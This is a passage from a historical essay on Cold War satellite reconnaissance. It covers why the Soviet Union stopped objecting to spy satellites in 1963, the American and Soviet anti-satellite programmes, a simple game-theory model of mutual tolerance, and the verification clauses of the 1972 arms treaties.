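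The case against Kissinger's refusal is stronger. By June 1972 both countries had large satellite programmes and a signed agreement that relied on them, so the main reasons for Soviet restraint in 1978 already existed. Johnson's remark had been in the newspapers for five years and had not stopped Moscow from signing. The last six years of "fact of" secrecy probably gained the United States little, although a newspaper report is easier to ignore than a formal announcement.

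It is harder to judge whether the earlier secrecy helped win Soviet acceptance, because nobody tried Leghorn's alternative. American officials believed that Soviet leaders felt freer to stay silent because Washington did. Soviet behavior fits that theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the Soviet government wanted to keep its own satellites. Soviet records might show whether the officials were right.

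Carter's announcement was also a narrow test of the theory. It covered only photographic satellites, and the government still withheld the photographs themselves. The United States did not acknowledge intercepting signals from space until 1996. Three months after the speech, *International Political Implications of Public Release of Selected Satellite Imagery or Information* (1979), written by officials from several agencies for a CIA-led task force, examined what would happen if the United States published some of the photographs. The officials expected by far the sharpest Soviet reaction if pictures of Soviet territory were released without permission, because that would publicly show that Moscow could not prevent "espionage" over its own land.

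They also noted that the Soviet Union had never officially changed its position and still reserved the right to act against reconnaissance unrelated to arms control. Silence about the satellites had let Soviet leaders avoid rejecting them in public, but also avoid accepting them.

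## Why did the Soviet Union stop objecting in 1963?

In April 1963 Soviet diplomats were still asking the United Nations to condemn satellites that gathered intelligence. In December they agreed to a declaration on the law of outer space that did not mention such satellites. The Soviet government had stopped pressing its objection, though officially it still considered the satellites unlawful.

The best contemporary accounts of the change are two secret American memoranda from 1964. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee that Kennedy had created to protect the satellites in negotiations. On 21 January he sent a memorandum, *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance*, to the secretaries of state and defence, the director of the CIA and several others. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, wrote the other,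 *Soviet Outer Space Policy*, as a contribution to a forthcoming intelligence estimate. Both men inferred Soviet thinking from UN negotiations, the Soviet press and reports of private conversations, and Johnson called his evidence inconclusive.

### From Kosmos 4 to the UN declaration

When the Soviet Union submitted its clause against intelligence satellites in September 1962, Zenit had already flown as Kosmos 4, and Soviet newspapers were writing less about American satellites. Alexis Johnson reported that the number of articles and statements about American reconnaissance satellites had fallen over the eighteen months before his report. The papers still noted launches of American "spy" satellites, but usually in two or three sentences summarising an American news agency story, without comment. If his dating is right, the press campaign began to weaken in about the middle of 1962, before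 the diplomatic campaign peaked.

On 3 July 1963 John McCone, the director of the CIA, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk by telephone that the agency, after trying for some time to find out, now knew that Soviet satellites were taking photographs. He added that the CIA had "good reproductions" of the pictures. The remark puzzled Aftergood (*In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images*, 2015) because historians had not known that the agency could obtain them.

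Khrushchev confirmed it himself five days later, in a conversation in Kiev with Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister. *Chruschtschows Westpolitik 1955 bis 1964* (Wettig, 2016) includes a German translation of the Soviet stenographer's record. Spaak had asked about an old proposal to inspect a belt of territory on either side of the line between the two blocs. Khrushchev said that it had involved flights over the area, and that the Soviet Union had opposed the overflights and photography that Eisenhower was then obsessed with. Nobody needed such flights now, he said, because the Soviet Union took wonderful photographs from space and the Americans evidently did too. He said he could show Spaak pictures of American cities and launch sites.

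Khrushchev's remark about satellites was a boast, and he made others that day, including that the Soviet Union would overtake the American economy by 1970 or sooner. According to the CIA's *Spaak's 8 July Conversation with Khrushchev*, Spaak told the NATO Council that Khrushchev's opinions had been vaguer and more confused than at their previous meeting in 1961. But the remark about satellites was clear enough. Although his government called space photography illegal, Khrushchev told a NATO minister that the Soviet Union practised it, and he did not complain that the Americans did the same.

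On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial ban on nuclear tests. In September Aleksei Adzhubei, Khrushchev's son-in-law, reportedly made a similar claim in Finland about Soviet satellite photographs. That autumn Soviet negotiators in the UN outer space committee stopped insisting on their clause against satellite reconnaissance. In October the General Assembly passed a resolution against putting nuclear weapons into orbit, and on 13 December it adopted its Declaration of Legal Principles on the exploration and use of outer space, which did not mention reconnaissance. The declaration settled two other disputes from 1962 by compromise. Private companies could operate in space if a government authorised and supervised them, and a state planning a potentially harmful experiment had to consult other states, whereas the Soviet draft had required their prior agreement.

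Alexis Johnson described the Soviet position on banning the satellites as "relaxed (but not abandoned)". He thought the Soviet delegation had changed its tactics significantly but had left itself free to raise the matter again.

In 1964 Khrushchev and lower-ranking Soviet officials went further in private. According to Hughes, they suggested that reconnaissance satellites made both other disarmament controls and American flights over Cuba unnecessary. Richelson notes that Khrushchev spoke about satellites often enough that by 1 June Hughes had written a separate paper analysing his statements.

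The United States was still photographing Cuba from U-2s, in case Soviet missiles returned. Khrushchev had good reason to recommend satellites, which would have spared his ally a continuing and obvious violation of its airspace, but they were not yet an adequate substitute. That autumn American officials studied what could replace the U-2 flights if they lost them. According to a chronology filed with the NRO's *Omnibus NSCID* (1974), cloud degraded 90 per cent of the first satellite photographs taken for this purpose. Officials expected a later mission's orbit to cover the whole island in four days, and found that it had some advantages. In November McCone acknowledged that the U-2 flights raised a political problem because they violated Cuban sovereignty. He said that satellites might be the answer but, according to *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), he was not optimistic.

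None of the Soviet remarks about satellites had appeared in the Soviet press. Hughes concluded that Soviet leaders had "privately come to accept spaceborne reconnaissance as a fact of life" but still publicly held that it was illegal. He thought they might well repeat that position if pressed in public.

### Satellites of its own

Hughes wrote that the Soviet Union was developing a reconnaissance programme "which it presumably must protect". Alexis Johnson was more cautious, and thought that the new attitude might come partly from Soviet experience with such satellites. He noted that the Soviet Union had launched many recoverable satellites in the past year. Some carried low-resolution cameras, and at about 10,000 pounds the spacecraft were heavy enough to carry better cameras. Johnson wrote only that the Soviet Union was "probably" engaged in reconnaissance, although McCone, who received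 the memorandum, had told Rusk six months earlier that it was.

This is probably the best single explanation. The Soviet Union's stake in its own satellites grew as it launched more of them, which can account for why its silence lasted. The timing is harder to explain, because Zenit had already been flying for a year when Soviet diplomats submitted their clause for the second time, in April 1963.

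This difficulty has two plausible explanations. The Soviets may not have thought a handful of early flights worth protecting, whereas by July 1963 Khrushchev had photographs he was proud of. Or the diplomats may have kept repeating an old position because nobody had told them what the Kosmos satellites were for. Soviet secrecy makes the second explanation believable, but no document shows that it happened.

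It is also unclear what Moscow needed to protect Zenit from. The United States defended observation from space and was not threatening Soviet satellites. The Soviet Union had flown Zenit while condemning CORONA, and could have tried to continue. The risk was that its own argument would be used against it once other governments realised what the Kosmos satellites were doing, and more launches made that more likely.

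### Unable to stop them or to shame them

Alexis Johnson thought that Soviet leaders were prepared to live with the American satellites "for the moment", partly because they had no feasible way to stop them. That would explain why they did not attack one, but it is a poor explanation for why they stopped complaining. A government can protest against something it can't stop, as Moscow had with the U-2. If American officials were right to expect a Soviet anti-satellite weapon by about 1963, the complaints also faded just as Moscow was becoming better able to attack the satellites.

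Soviet leaders may also have had less to gain from secrecy by then, because the satellites had already exposed their most damaging secret. Wettig argues that by the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown Washington that Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles, and that his threats over Berlin therefore lost their force. In 1962 he tried to compensate for his shortage of long-range missiles by putting medium-range ones in Cuba, but the Americans found them before they were ready. However, the Soviet Union was building new missiles and presumably wanted to hide their locations, so this can be only part of the answer.

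Moscow's campaign at the United Nations had won little support outside the Soviet bloc. Alexis Johnson found that most other states accepted the satellites and were indifferent to the politics, which he considered satisfactory for the United States. Hughes doubted that Moscow would gain much by reviving its charges there. This fits the Soviet delegation's decision not to insist on the clause in the autumn of 1963. The committee worked by consensus, so insisting would have blocked a declaration of principles that the Soviet Union had itself proposed, over a condemnation that few other states wanted.

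But the lack of interest was already plain in December 1962, and the Soviet delegation still put the clause in its revised draft four months later. Failure at the United Nations also doesn't explain why Khrushchev privately offered to show his opponents the photographs the Soviet Union had been taking of them, since it could have dropped its objection without making that offer.

### Cameras instead of inspectors

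Khrushchev also used satellites to help him keep foreign inspectors out. When Spaak raised inspection, Khrushchev said that in this respect the Soviet leaders were Muslims, who could let only eunuchs into their harem. According to Wettig's record, Khrushchev did offer observation posts at airfields, ports, and railway and road junctions throughout the country, so that neither side could secretly gather troops for an attack. But he refused any control of strategic missile sites.

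He was similarly selective about how nuclear tests could be monitored. If the ban covered underground tests, he would allow "black boxes", automatic instruments for recording underground explosions, on Soviet territory. But he had withdrawn an earlier offer of two or three inspections, and he told Spaak that he would not let anyone dig, fly or drive around the country looking for evidence.

Perry later wrote that Khrushchev had suggested to Spaak that satellites could verify a test ban in place of on-site inspection. Perry was citing a 1976 book that relied on a 1964 speech, and the Soviet record of the conversation does not support his account. In that record, the two men finish discussing inspections for a test ban well before Khrushchev mentions satellites. He brings them up as a replacement for photography from aircraft, and he made the same argument about Cuba the following year. Hughes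 attributes the broader claim, that satellites made other disarmament controls unnecessary, to Khrushchev and other officials in 1964.

American arms control officials had independently reached the same view about aircraft. A paper attached to Alexis Johnson's memorandum stated that satellites now effectively gave the United States the "open skies" coverage that Eisenhower had asked for in 1955. The officials still wanted other ways of collecting information, however, and did not agree that photographs could replace them all.

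Hughes expected the Soviet Union to eventually use the satellites to its own advantage by proposing them as the only means of checking a disarmament agreement. It had already agreed in principle that satellites could be used to detect nuclear tests in space. He was much less sure that the loss of secrecy would eventually persuade Moscow to accept general disarmament under international control, since that would still involve intrusive inspection and reveal a good deal of military technology.

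His prediction about inspection turned out to be roughly right. But the wish to keep inspectors out explains the private remarks better than it explains the Soviet decision at the United Nations in 1963. The Soviet Union had long refused inspectors without any help from satellites, and the test ban it signed that August avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. Also, if Moscow wanted to offer satellites as an alternative to inspectors, it would eventually have to stop publicly calling satellites illegal, which it had not done.

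### The thaw after Cuba

The improvement in relations fits the timing best. On 10 June, two months after Soviet diplomats resubmitted their clause, Kennedy urged Americans in a speech to re-examine their attitude to the Cold War. Khrushchev later told Spaak that this was a good direction if it lasted, and a week after that conversation the American envoy Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban. The State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports that Khrushchev hoped for an agreement and joked that Harriman had not yet started work as his assistant, a job Khrushchev had once offered him.

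The test ban followed within weeks, then the resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit and the declaration on space law. Both governments wanted agreements that year, and an argument about espionage would have made the space law declaration impossible. Such agreements also required the Soviet Union to give up little. Hughes noted that it liked declarations of principle, which set useful precedents and did not require it to reveal any military technology.

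Wettig gives good reason not to overstate the thaw. He argues that Khrushchev's aims in Germany were the same after the Cuban crisis as before it, but that Khrushchev no longer made every other agreement wait for a German settlement. Khrushchev cheerfully told Spaak that he would keep the West's corns under his boot heel in Berlin and tread on them from time to time. He was therefore willing to keep quarrelling over things he cared about even as relations improved, so his dropping the complaint about satellites suggests that he no longer cared very much about it.

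The thaw cannot account for the decline in press attacks, which seems to have begun before the Cuban crisis. It also does not explain why Soviet restraint continued after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964. The most likely explanation is that the Soviet Union's own satellites gave it a lasting reason to drop the objection, other countries' indifference meant it lost little by doing so, and the negotiations of 1963 provided the occasion. The evidence is not good enough to say how much each contributed.

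### Was it a bargain?

Gerald Steinberg's *Satellite Reconnaissance* (1983) attributes the acceptance of the satellites to informal bargaining. On this kind of account, the two governments reached a tacit understanding like those Schelling described, rather than Moscow deciding alone that its complaints were pointless. Such a bargain can last only if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other.

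Some of the two governments' behaviour looks like an exchange. The United States had avoided forcing a vote on reconnaissance, and the Soviet Union then dropped its clause against it. Alexis Johnson's committee noticed the change and decided in January 1964 that the United States did not need to tell others more about its satellites. By then, each government was leaving the other's satellites alone and saying little about its own.

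Bargaining would also explain why the Soviet Union stopped objecting but did not endorse the American view that observation from space was lawful. If it had merely wanted to protect Zenit, it could have endorsed that view. A tacit understanding required less, since the Soviet Union could stop objecting without admitting anything. But Hughes had a simpler explanation. He thought Soviet officials were generally slow to accept fixed legal definitions in space, because the field was new and they did not yet know where all their interests lay. By saying nothing, they kept the option of objecting later.

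It is also unclear whether either side thought it was making a deal. The United States had its own reasons for keeping quiet, and had been doing so since before the Soviet Union changed its position. Khrushchev made his remark to Spaak in the middle of a long conversation that was mostly about Germany and disarmament, which would have been an odd way to send Washington a signal. Alexis Johnson described the Soviet government as putting up with something it could not prevent and was beginning to do itself, rather than as trading concessions.

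Soviet records could help settle this, but few are available. Wettig's volume contains 32 documents from November 1962 to July 1964, mostly records of Khrushchev's conversations with foreign visitors. Wettig noted in 2016 that the main Russian documents on the Cuban crisis were still closed. The conversation with Spaak shows what Khrushchev was willing to tell a NATO minister, which may not be what he told his own diplomats and generals. The most useful document would be the instructions Moscow sent its UN delegation before the autumn negotiations. They might show whether Moscow gave up the clause as a concession to the Americans or because somebody had pointed out that it also applied to Zenit.

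## What kept the satellites safe before there was a treaty?

In the autumn of 1963, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to reconnaissance satellites. On 1 November, it also launched the first prototype of a spacecraft designed to destroy them. The United States already had a nuclear-armed missile ready for the same purpose. Both countries spent the 1960s preparing to attack each other's satellites, but neither is known to have done so before the treaties of 1972.

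### American missiles with nuclear warheads

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear device 248 miles above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. *Shooting Down a "Star"* (Chun 2000) reports that the test knocked out electrical systems in Hawaii, 715 miles away, and damaged two secret US Air Force satellites and Ariel, a joint British-American satellite. Radiation from the explosion, trapped by the earth's magnetic field, went on damaging satellites that passed through it.

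The test showed that a nuclear warhead could disable a satellite without hitting it, so a fairly inaccurate missile would do. The US Army adapted its Nike-Zeus anti-missile rocket, which was based at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and could climb to 174 miles. In May 1963 one came close to a specially equipped rocket stage in orbit. The next month the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, ordered the Army to keep one missile ready, because he wanted to be able to have a satellite destroyed "by a phone call".

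McNamara soon preferred an Air Force system, Program 437, which used old Thor missiles on Johnston Island, south-west of Hawaii. According to The Space Review, a Thor could reach about 830 miles and carried a one-megaton warhead, which engineers expected to knock out any satellite within five miles. Three test launches between February and April 1964 succeeded and a fourth, in May, failed. From June, the Air Force kept two armed missiles on alert. Its trackers needed six to twelve hours to work out a satellite's path, and the crew then had a five-second window to launch.

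The Kennedy administration wanted anti-satellite weapons mainly in case the Soviet Union put nuclear bombs into orbit. President Johnson revealed their existence in September 1964, after Barry Goldwater, his election opponent, had called him soft on defence. Moscow therefore knew that the United States could retaliate if it lost a satellite.

But the weapon would have been a poor choice for destroying a spy satellite. According to The Space Review, the explosion would probably have crippled every other satellite within several thousand kilometres, including American ones. Soviet leaders might also have taken it for the start of a nuclear war. After 1963 the test ban barred both countries from testing such a weapon in space with a live warhead.

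American officials were cautious even about photographing a Soviet satellite. The Air Force had built a version of Program 437 that carried a camera from the CORONA reconnaissance satellite instead of a warhead, and in January 1966 it used this to photograph a spent American rocket stage and recovered the film. It planned to photograph a Soviet satellite in April, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the United States Intelligence Board, which brought together the heads of the intelligence agencies, vetoed the flight as too provocative. The board argued that Moscow had undoubtedly identified Johnston Island as an anti-satellite base and might take any launch from there as a nuclear attack on its satellites. A separate base would have cost too much, so the Air Force cancelled the camera programme in November. This is good evidence of American restraint, but the stated reason was the danger of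 a misunderstanding. Chun mentions no concern about breaking an unspoken bargain.

By then the war in Vietnam was taking money and people away from Program 437. The Air Force moved the warheads into storage, and in October 1970 it cut the staff on Johnston Island to a few caretakers. After that, the Air Force would have needed 30 days to prepare an attack.

### The Soviet satellite destroyer

Vladimir Chelomei, a leading Soviet missile designer, conceived the Soviet anti-satellite weapon in 1959. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *IS anti-satellite system*, an official Russian history published after the Cold War dates the decision to build it to March 1961 and calls it a response to American militarisation of space. RussianSpaceWeb concludes that the weapon was meant to counter spy satellites. Siddiqi (1997), in *The Soviet Co-Orbital Anti-Satellite System*, notes that Soviet authorities said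 little or nothing officially about the programme during the Cold War, so the reasons for it are uncertain.

The weapon was called IS, short for the Russian for "satellite destroyer". It was co-orbital, meaning it went into orbit itself before closing in on its target. In most tests it climbed into a higher orbit than the target's, dived towards it using a homing system, and exploded nearby, spraying it with shrapnel. The attack took about three and a half hours from launch. The explosive was conventional, so it produced no radiation that could damage Soviet satellites, but each explosion left debris in orbit.

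Prototypes of the Soviet anti-satellite weapon flew in November 1963 and April 1964, but later that year Khrushchev cancelled the rocket meant to launch it. Test flights resumed in October 1967 on a different rocket. In October 1968 a spacecraft called Kosmos 249 flew past a target satellite and exploded. Western analysts thought it had missed, but Russian sources suggest it was only testing the homing system. On 1 November Kosmos 252 exploded within about a kilometre of the same target, close enough to destroy an ordinary satellite.

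The Soviet Union may already have had a cruder way to attack satellites. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* that the US State Department later published, American analysts reported no evidence of a Soviet anti-satellite programme, but they thought Soviet nuclear-armed missiles could almost certainly destroy or disable American satellites up to about 2,300 miles high. That method had the same drawbacks as Program 437.

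Until late 1968, the Soviet Union had not shown that it could destroy a satellite without a nuclear explosion, so it may have held back partly because it lacked the means. The three and a half years between the 1968 test and the 1972 treaties are better evidence that it chose to hold back. By the end of 1971, it had sent interceptors against targets at heights from about 140 to more than 600 miles, and the lowest targets were in the range where photographic satellites flew.

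### What the Outer Space Treaty left out

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did little to protect reconnaissance satellites. It banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and let all states use space freely in accordance with international law, but it did not mention reconnaissance. The Soviet Union could therefore sign it without accepting the American argument that observation from space was lawful.

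The ban on orbiting nuclear weapons also did not cover either country's anti-satellite weapon. The Thor's nuclear warhead did not go into orbit, and the Soviet weapon, which did, was not nuclear.

*Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk* says both superpowers interpreted the treaty as protecting satellites used for purposes such as early warning and verification. American officials were less confident that it would do so in practice. In May 1971 an official wrote in the National Reconnaissance Office's *Satellite Contingency Planning* (1971) that the treaty made states liable for damage to other countries' objects in space, but that neither it nor international law would prevent the Soviet Union from trying to destroy an American satellite. He added that they would give the United States "a sound basis to decry" an attack at the United Nations and before the world.

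Washington still refused to admit that it had reconnaissance satellites, so a public protest would have been awkward. The memo therefore recommended that the United States raise the matter whether or not the lost satellite had been a reconnaissance one. It also warned against one possible response to suspected interference. Censors have blacked out the response, but the reason given was that reacting defensively might suggest that the United States doubted its right to fly over the Soviet Union.

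### When is being watched worth putting up with?

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how owning satellites could give a state a reason to leave its rival's alone. It comes from the theory of repeated games, which is about how people or states behave when they face the same choice repeatedly.

Suppose that in each period, say a year, two rivals can each tolerate or destroy the other's satellites. Let *v* be the value a state gets from its own satellites in one period, and *h* the harm it suffers from being watched. Let *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives the next period relative to the present one.

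A state that tolerates its rival's satellites gets *v* − *h* in every period. If it attacks, it gets *v* once, because its own satellites are still working and nobody is watching it. Its rival then retaliates, and from the next period on neither state has any satellites, so the attacker gets nothing. Adding up all the periods, with each one weighted by *δ* relative to the one before, makes tolerance worth (*v* − *h*) / (1 − *δ*), while attacking is worth *v*. Tolerance is at least as good as attacking if:

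(*v* − *h*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *v*, which simplifies to *h* ≤ *δv*.

If *v* is 10 and *δ* is 0.9, the state will tolerate harm of up to 9. If the harm is 6, for example, tolerance is worth 40 and attacking is worth 10. A state with no satellites of its own has a *v* of zero, so it won't tolerate any harm if it can attack.

This fits the Soviet Union's behaviour reasonably well. When it shot down the U-2 in 1960, it had no spy flights over the United States to lose. By 1968, when it had shown that it could destroy a satellite, it was flying many reconnaissance satellites of its own. But its behaviour could have had other causes, such as fear of nuclear war.

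The condition also has to hold for both states, so the arrangement is only as strong as the commitment of the state that would lose less if it ended. That was probably the Soviet Union, which relied less on satellites to learn about its rival and had more secrets for American satellites to find.

The calculation assumes that one attack ends the watching, at least until the rival retaliates. But both countries launched reconnaissance satellites often and could replace a lost one, so an attacker would have had to keep shooting, which made attacking less attractive. The calculation also assumes that retaliation is certain and complete. But by late 1970 the United States would have needed a month to prepare its own weapon, and would then have risked crippling its own satellites. It could have retaliated in other ways, such as breaking off the arms talks, but the Soviet Union could not have known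 what it would do.

The values could also change quickly in a crisis. A government that expected war within days would care little about next year's photographs. With *δ* at 0.2, the state in the example would tolerate harm of only 2. Its rival's satellites might also do more harm if they were finding targets for an attack. Yet according to The Space Review, American planners assumed until the mid-1970s that reconnaissance satellites were stabilising in a crisis and therefore "sanctioned", or safe from attack. The satellites may indeed have calmed both sides by showing that no attack was coming. This would lower *h*, but the calculation cannot show whether it would outweigh the other two effects.

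### The 1970 paper on tacit acceptance

According to a declassified American paper from 1970, the satellites operated unimpeded because they were tacitly accepted. The paper also raised the possibility that satellites could be interfered with in subtler ways than destroying them, and that new kinds of satellite could upset the arrangement.

Both concerns point to weaknesses in the kind of bargain the calculation describes. A state has to know it has been attacked before it can retaliate. Satellites often failed on their own, so a state that secretly damaged one might hope its rival would blame a faulty part. The rival might also suspect an attack when there had been none.

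New satellites could upset the unwritten arrangement by making surveillance more harmful to the country being watched. The Soviet Union had come to tolerate satellites that took photographs and returned the film days later, but it had made no promise about anything more capable. In June 1970 the United States launched the first RHYOLITE, designed to intercept Soviet missile telemetry and potentially far better at it than earlier satellites. It was unclear whether the arrangement covered such a satellite.

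### October 1970 and the false rumours

The Soviet Union tested its weapon again in October 1970, after a gap of almost two years. It launched a target, Kosmos 373, on 20 October. Three days later an interceptor, Kosmos 374, passed too far away to destroy it and exploded anyway. On 30 October another, Kosmos 375, exploded within range.

American radar followed the tests, and news of them leaked to the press. The third round of the SALT I talks began soon afterwards. According to The Space Review, by the time the round ended in December, American officials believed that the two sides had reached an implied "understanding" not to interfere with each other's means of verification. They thought the Soviet Union wanted to protect its own satellites, which is the same motive as in the calculation. Moscow was testing an anti-satellite weapon while its negotiators were moving towards a promise not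 to use one. The two were compatible, since a state that expects restraint from its rival may still want to be able to retaliate.

Early in 1971, the French press reported that the Soviet Union had gone further and destroyed an American spy satellite. A paper based on these reports, reproduced in the National Reconnaissance Office's *Discussion of "Spy Satellite" Programs* (1971), attributed the destruction to a laser. It also reversed the roles in the October tests, saying that Kosmos 373 had destroyed the other two satellites.

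NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, raised the report with American SALT negotiators in Brussels on 24 February. Ministers worried that an eventual agreement might not include a specific promise of non-interference. General Royal Allison, a member of the American delegation, replied that he had no information, and staff at the National Reconnaissance Office had none either. They suspected that the journalists had misunderstood problems with a new missile-warning satellite, known as 647, which had entered the wrong orbit in November after its rocket malfunctioned.

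The rumour was false, but it showed how easily an accident could look like an attack, especially soon after a weapons test. The United States could dismiss it because its engineers knew what had gone wrong, but its allies did not know, and secrecy made it harder to reassure them. The officer who reviewed the paper seemed more troubled that people had discussed American spy satellites at an international meeting, and he recommended asking the CIA to remind the negotiators of the rules.

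The day after the Brussels meeting, another Soviet interceptor exploded within range of its target. Two more tests followed in 1971, the last on 3 December, and the Soviet Union then tested no interceptors until 1976. RussianSpaceWeb links the pause to the ABM Treaty, while Siddiqi says the Soviets wanted to improve the atmosphere for the SALT talks. The December test came more than five months before the treaty was signed, which fits Siddiqi's explanation slightly better. But the Soviet Union had earlier gone almost two years between tests, so a few months without one may not have meant anything.

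In September 1972, four months after the signing, the Soviet Union launched another target satellite but never sent an interceptor after it. The military may have been preparing a test that somebody then called off, but no available Soviet document confirms this. Moscow kept the weapon during the pause in testing and declared it operational in February 1973.

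## What exactly did the 1972 treaties protect?

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. In both, each government promised to check on the other with its own technical equipment, not to interfere with the other's equipment, and not to hide from it. Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, describes these as the first arms control agreements to protect monitoring satellites. The promises were binding, but the negotiators defined very few of the terms used in them.

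### An agreement without inspectors

Satellites ended the long deadlock over on-site inspection because they let American analysts count missile silos from outside the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders could then accept limits on their weapons without letting in foreign inspectors, and American leaders could accept a treaty because they no longer had to rely on Soviet promises.

Perry writes that some Americans working on arms control had argued since 1965 that satellites would be enough to verify an agreement. Paul Warnke publicly suggested the same in a speech in October 1967, and officials then confirmed to the Washington Star that this was a change of policy (Sherman 1967, *Pentagon Voids On-Site Policing for ABM Pact*). They said that aerial reconnaissance could show when someone had bulldozed a missile defence site, and that neither side could realistically fool the other.

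But the officials had dropped the demand for inspectors only in the case of missile defences. Warnke said that substantial cuts in offensive missiles would still require international inspection. The Interim Agreement later avoided this problem by mostly freezing launchers at existing numbers instead of cutting them.

According to Perry, the United States was privately willing after July 1968 to accept arms limits without close inspection, but it kept asking for inspectors until the Soviet Union ruled them out in 1970. Perry doubts that the United States would have gone through with inspection anyway, because Soviet inspectors could have gone from silo to silo, looking inside the nose cones of American missiles. He also quotes the journalist John Newhouse, who pointed out that the Soviet Union had little to gain from inspecting a country that concealed so little.

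### Limits that satellites could check

The ABM Treaty allowed each side missile defences in two places, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles. A third site would have needed launchers and radars, which satellites could find.

The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. According to Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), the United States had 1,054 of these launchers, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. The agreement also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, and each side could reach its cap only by dismantling older launchers. The agreement was to last five years.

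The negotiators left out weapons that satellites could not reliably count. The United States had wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because their numbers would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused. Six days before the signing, the American delegation withdrew the proposal and declared that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Neither of the 1972 agreements limited how many warheads an offensive missile could carry.

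A ban on testing multiple warheads might also have outlawed the satellites that returned film to Earth. In 1969 American officials considered prohibiting the release of several objects in space, which is what a missile with multiple warheads does. But the satellites also released film capsules. CORONA and GAMBIT each carried two by then, and HEXAGON would carry four. According to The Space Review, Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reported in October that his office had looked for a way to tell a capsule from a warhead and failed. Capsules slowed down high in the atmosphere, whereas warheads usually fell through it at great speed, but a country could test a warhead that slowed down early. Weight and rocket motors didn't reliably distinguish them either. Allen concluded that nobody could write a precise, verifiable ban on multiple warheads that would still allow the satellites. Another obstacle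 to a ban was that the United States was developing multiple warheads itself.

### Three promises and their gaps

The verification promises are in Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement, which are worded identically except for the name of the agreement. Under both, each side "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal" to check compliance. The word "shall" made this a duty, though NTI summarises it as a right. The words "at its disposal" let each government use whatever it had without declaring it to the other, and neither article lists the kinds of equipment that count.

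The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972) records a partial answer, which the heads of the two delegations initialled alongside the treaty. They agreed not to deploy certain radars with a strength above three million, calculated by multiplying a radar's power in watts by its antenna area in square metres. They exempted radars used as national technical means, so the term could cover a radar on the ground, but they gave no test for deciding whether a radar was really there to check a treaty. They also did not mention aircraft, ships or the American listening posts around the edge of the Soviet Union, which together collected much of the telemetry from Soviet missile tests.

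Whatever monitoring equipment a government chose, the treaties required it to use that equipment in a way "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". The two governments had argued over those principles in 1962, and Moscow had never withdrawn its view that spying from orbit broke them. Each could agree to the wording and believe that it supported its own position.

The promise not to interfere covered only equipment operating in accordance with that first paragraph. A satellite that broke international law, or did something other than check the treaty, would arguably have had no protection. The treaties also did not define interference. Destroying a satellite would clearly qualify, but jamming its signals or dazzling its camera was less clear. Neither side was forbidden to own or test anti-satellite weapons, so the Soviet Union could keep its interceptor.

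Each side also promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification, though both remained free to hide anything the agreements did not limit. The agreements exempted "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could keep doing so. Perry calls this exemption a "grandfather clause". By December 1970, American officials already thought the two sides had an understanding that concealment would be wrong only if it departed from established building practices.

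The Americans worried particularly about submarines, because the Interim Agreement limited them and a covered dock could hide them. On 20 May the American delegation stressed the importance of applying Article V to "fitting out or berthing submarines", but this was a unilateral statement and did not bind the Soviet Union.

Representatives of the two governments were to discuss ambiguous cases like these in a Standing Consultative Commission, but the agreements provided no judge to settle them. A government that was still dissatisfied could withdraw from the Interim Agreement with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Withdrawal would also end the agreement's protection for satellites.

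### Where verification ended and espionage began

In 1970 Soviet negotiators made clear that they distinguished between permissible national means and espionage, but they never put the distinction into treaty language. Perry reports that their one example of espionage was the U-2 flights, and that nobody established whether they objected because the plane flew in Soviet airspace or because its photographs were so detailed.

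If the Soviet objection to the U-2 was that it entered their airspace, it didn't apply to any satellite. If the objection was to the detail of its photographs, GAMBIT was already open to the same objection, since it could match the U-2. Perry thought it conceivable that Soviet officials believed American satellites were inferior to the U-2 in some respect. In that case, they might later decide that a better satellite was an espionage device and that they were free to interfere with it. He writes that the American delegation "did not inquire too closely".

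A line based on purpose would have been no easier to draw, since the same photographs served both verification and target planning.

### The dispute of February 1972

The American delegation wanted something firmer on the record, so it planned to state that the treaty's duty to use national technical means would "not require changes from current operating practices and procedures." The statement would have treated each side's existing surveillance as acceptable, as the grandfather clause did for existing concealment. According to The Space Review, the Soviet delegation had agreed to stay silent when the Americans introduced it. The United States could later have cited that silence as a sign of consent.

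On 2 February 1972, two days before that round of talks ended in Vienna, the Soviet delegation changed its position. If the Americans introduced the statement, the Soviets would reply that Article XII was adequate and needed no interpretation. That reply would have weakened the statement, because much of its value depended on the Soviets not answering it, though it would not have called the satellites unlawful. The declassified American account does not explain the change.

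American agencies were already arguing about how formal the interpretations of the treaty texts should be. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt (1972) told their boss, Henry Kissinger, in the briefing memo *SALT -- Verification Panel Meeting, 9 February* that the issue had caused "considerable confusion and debate" over the previous two weeks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary's office wanted each side to initial the interpretations, while others apparently thought it was enough to read them out at a formal meeting.

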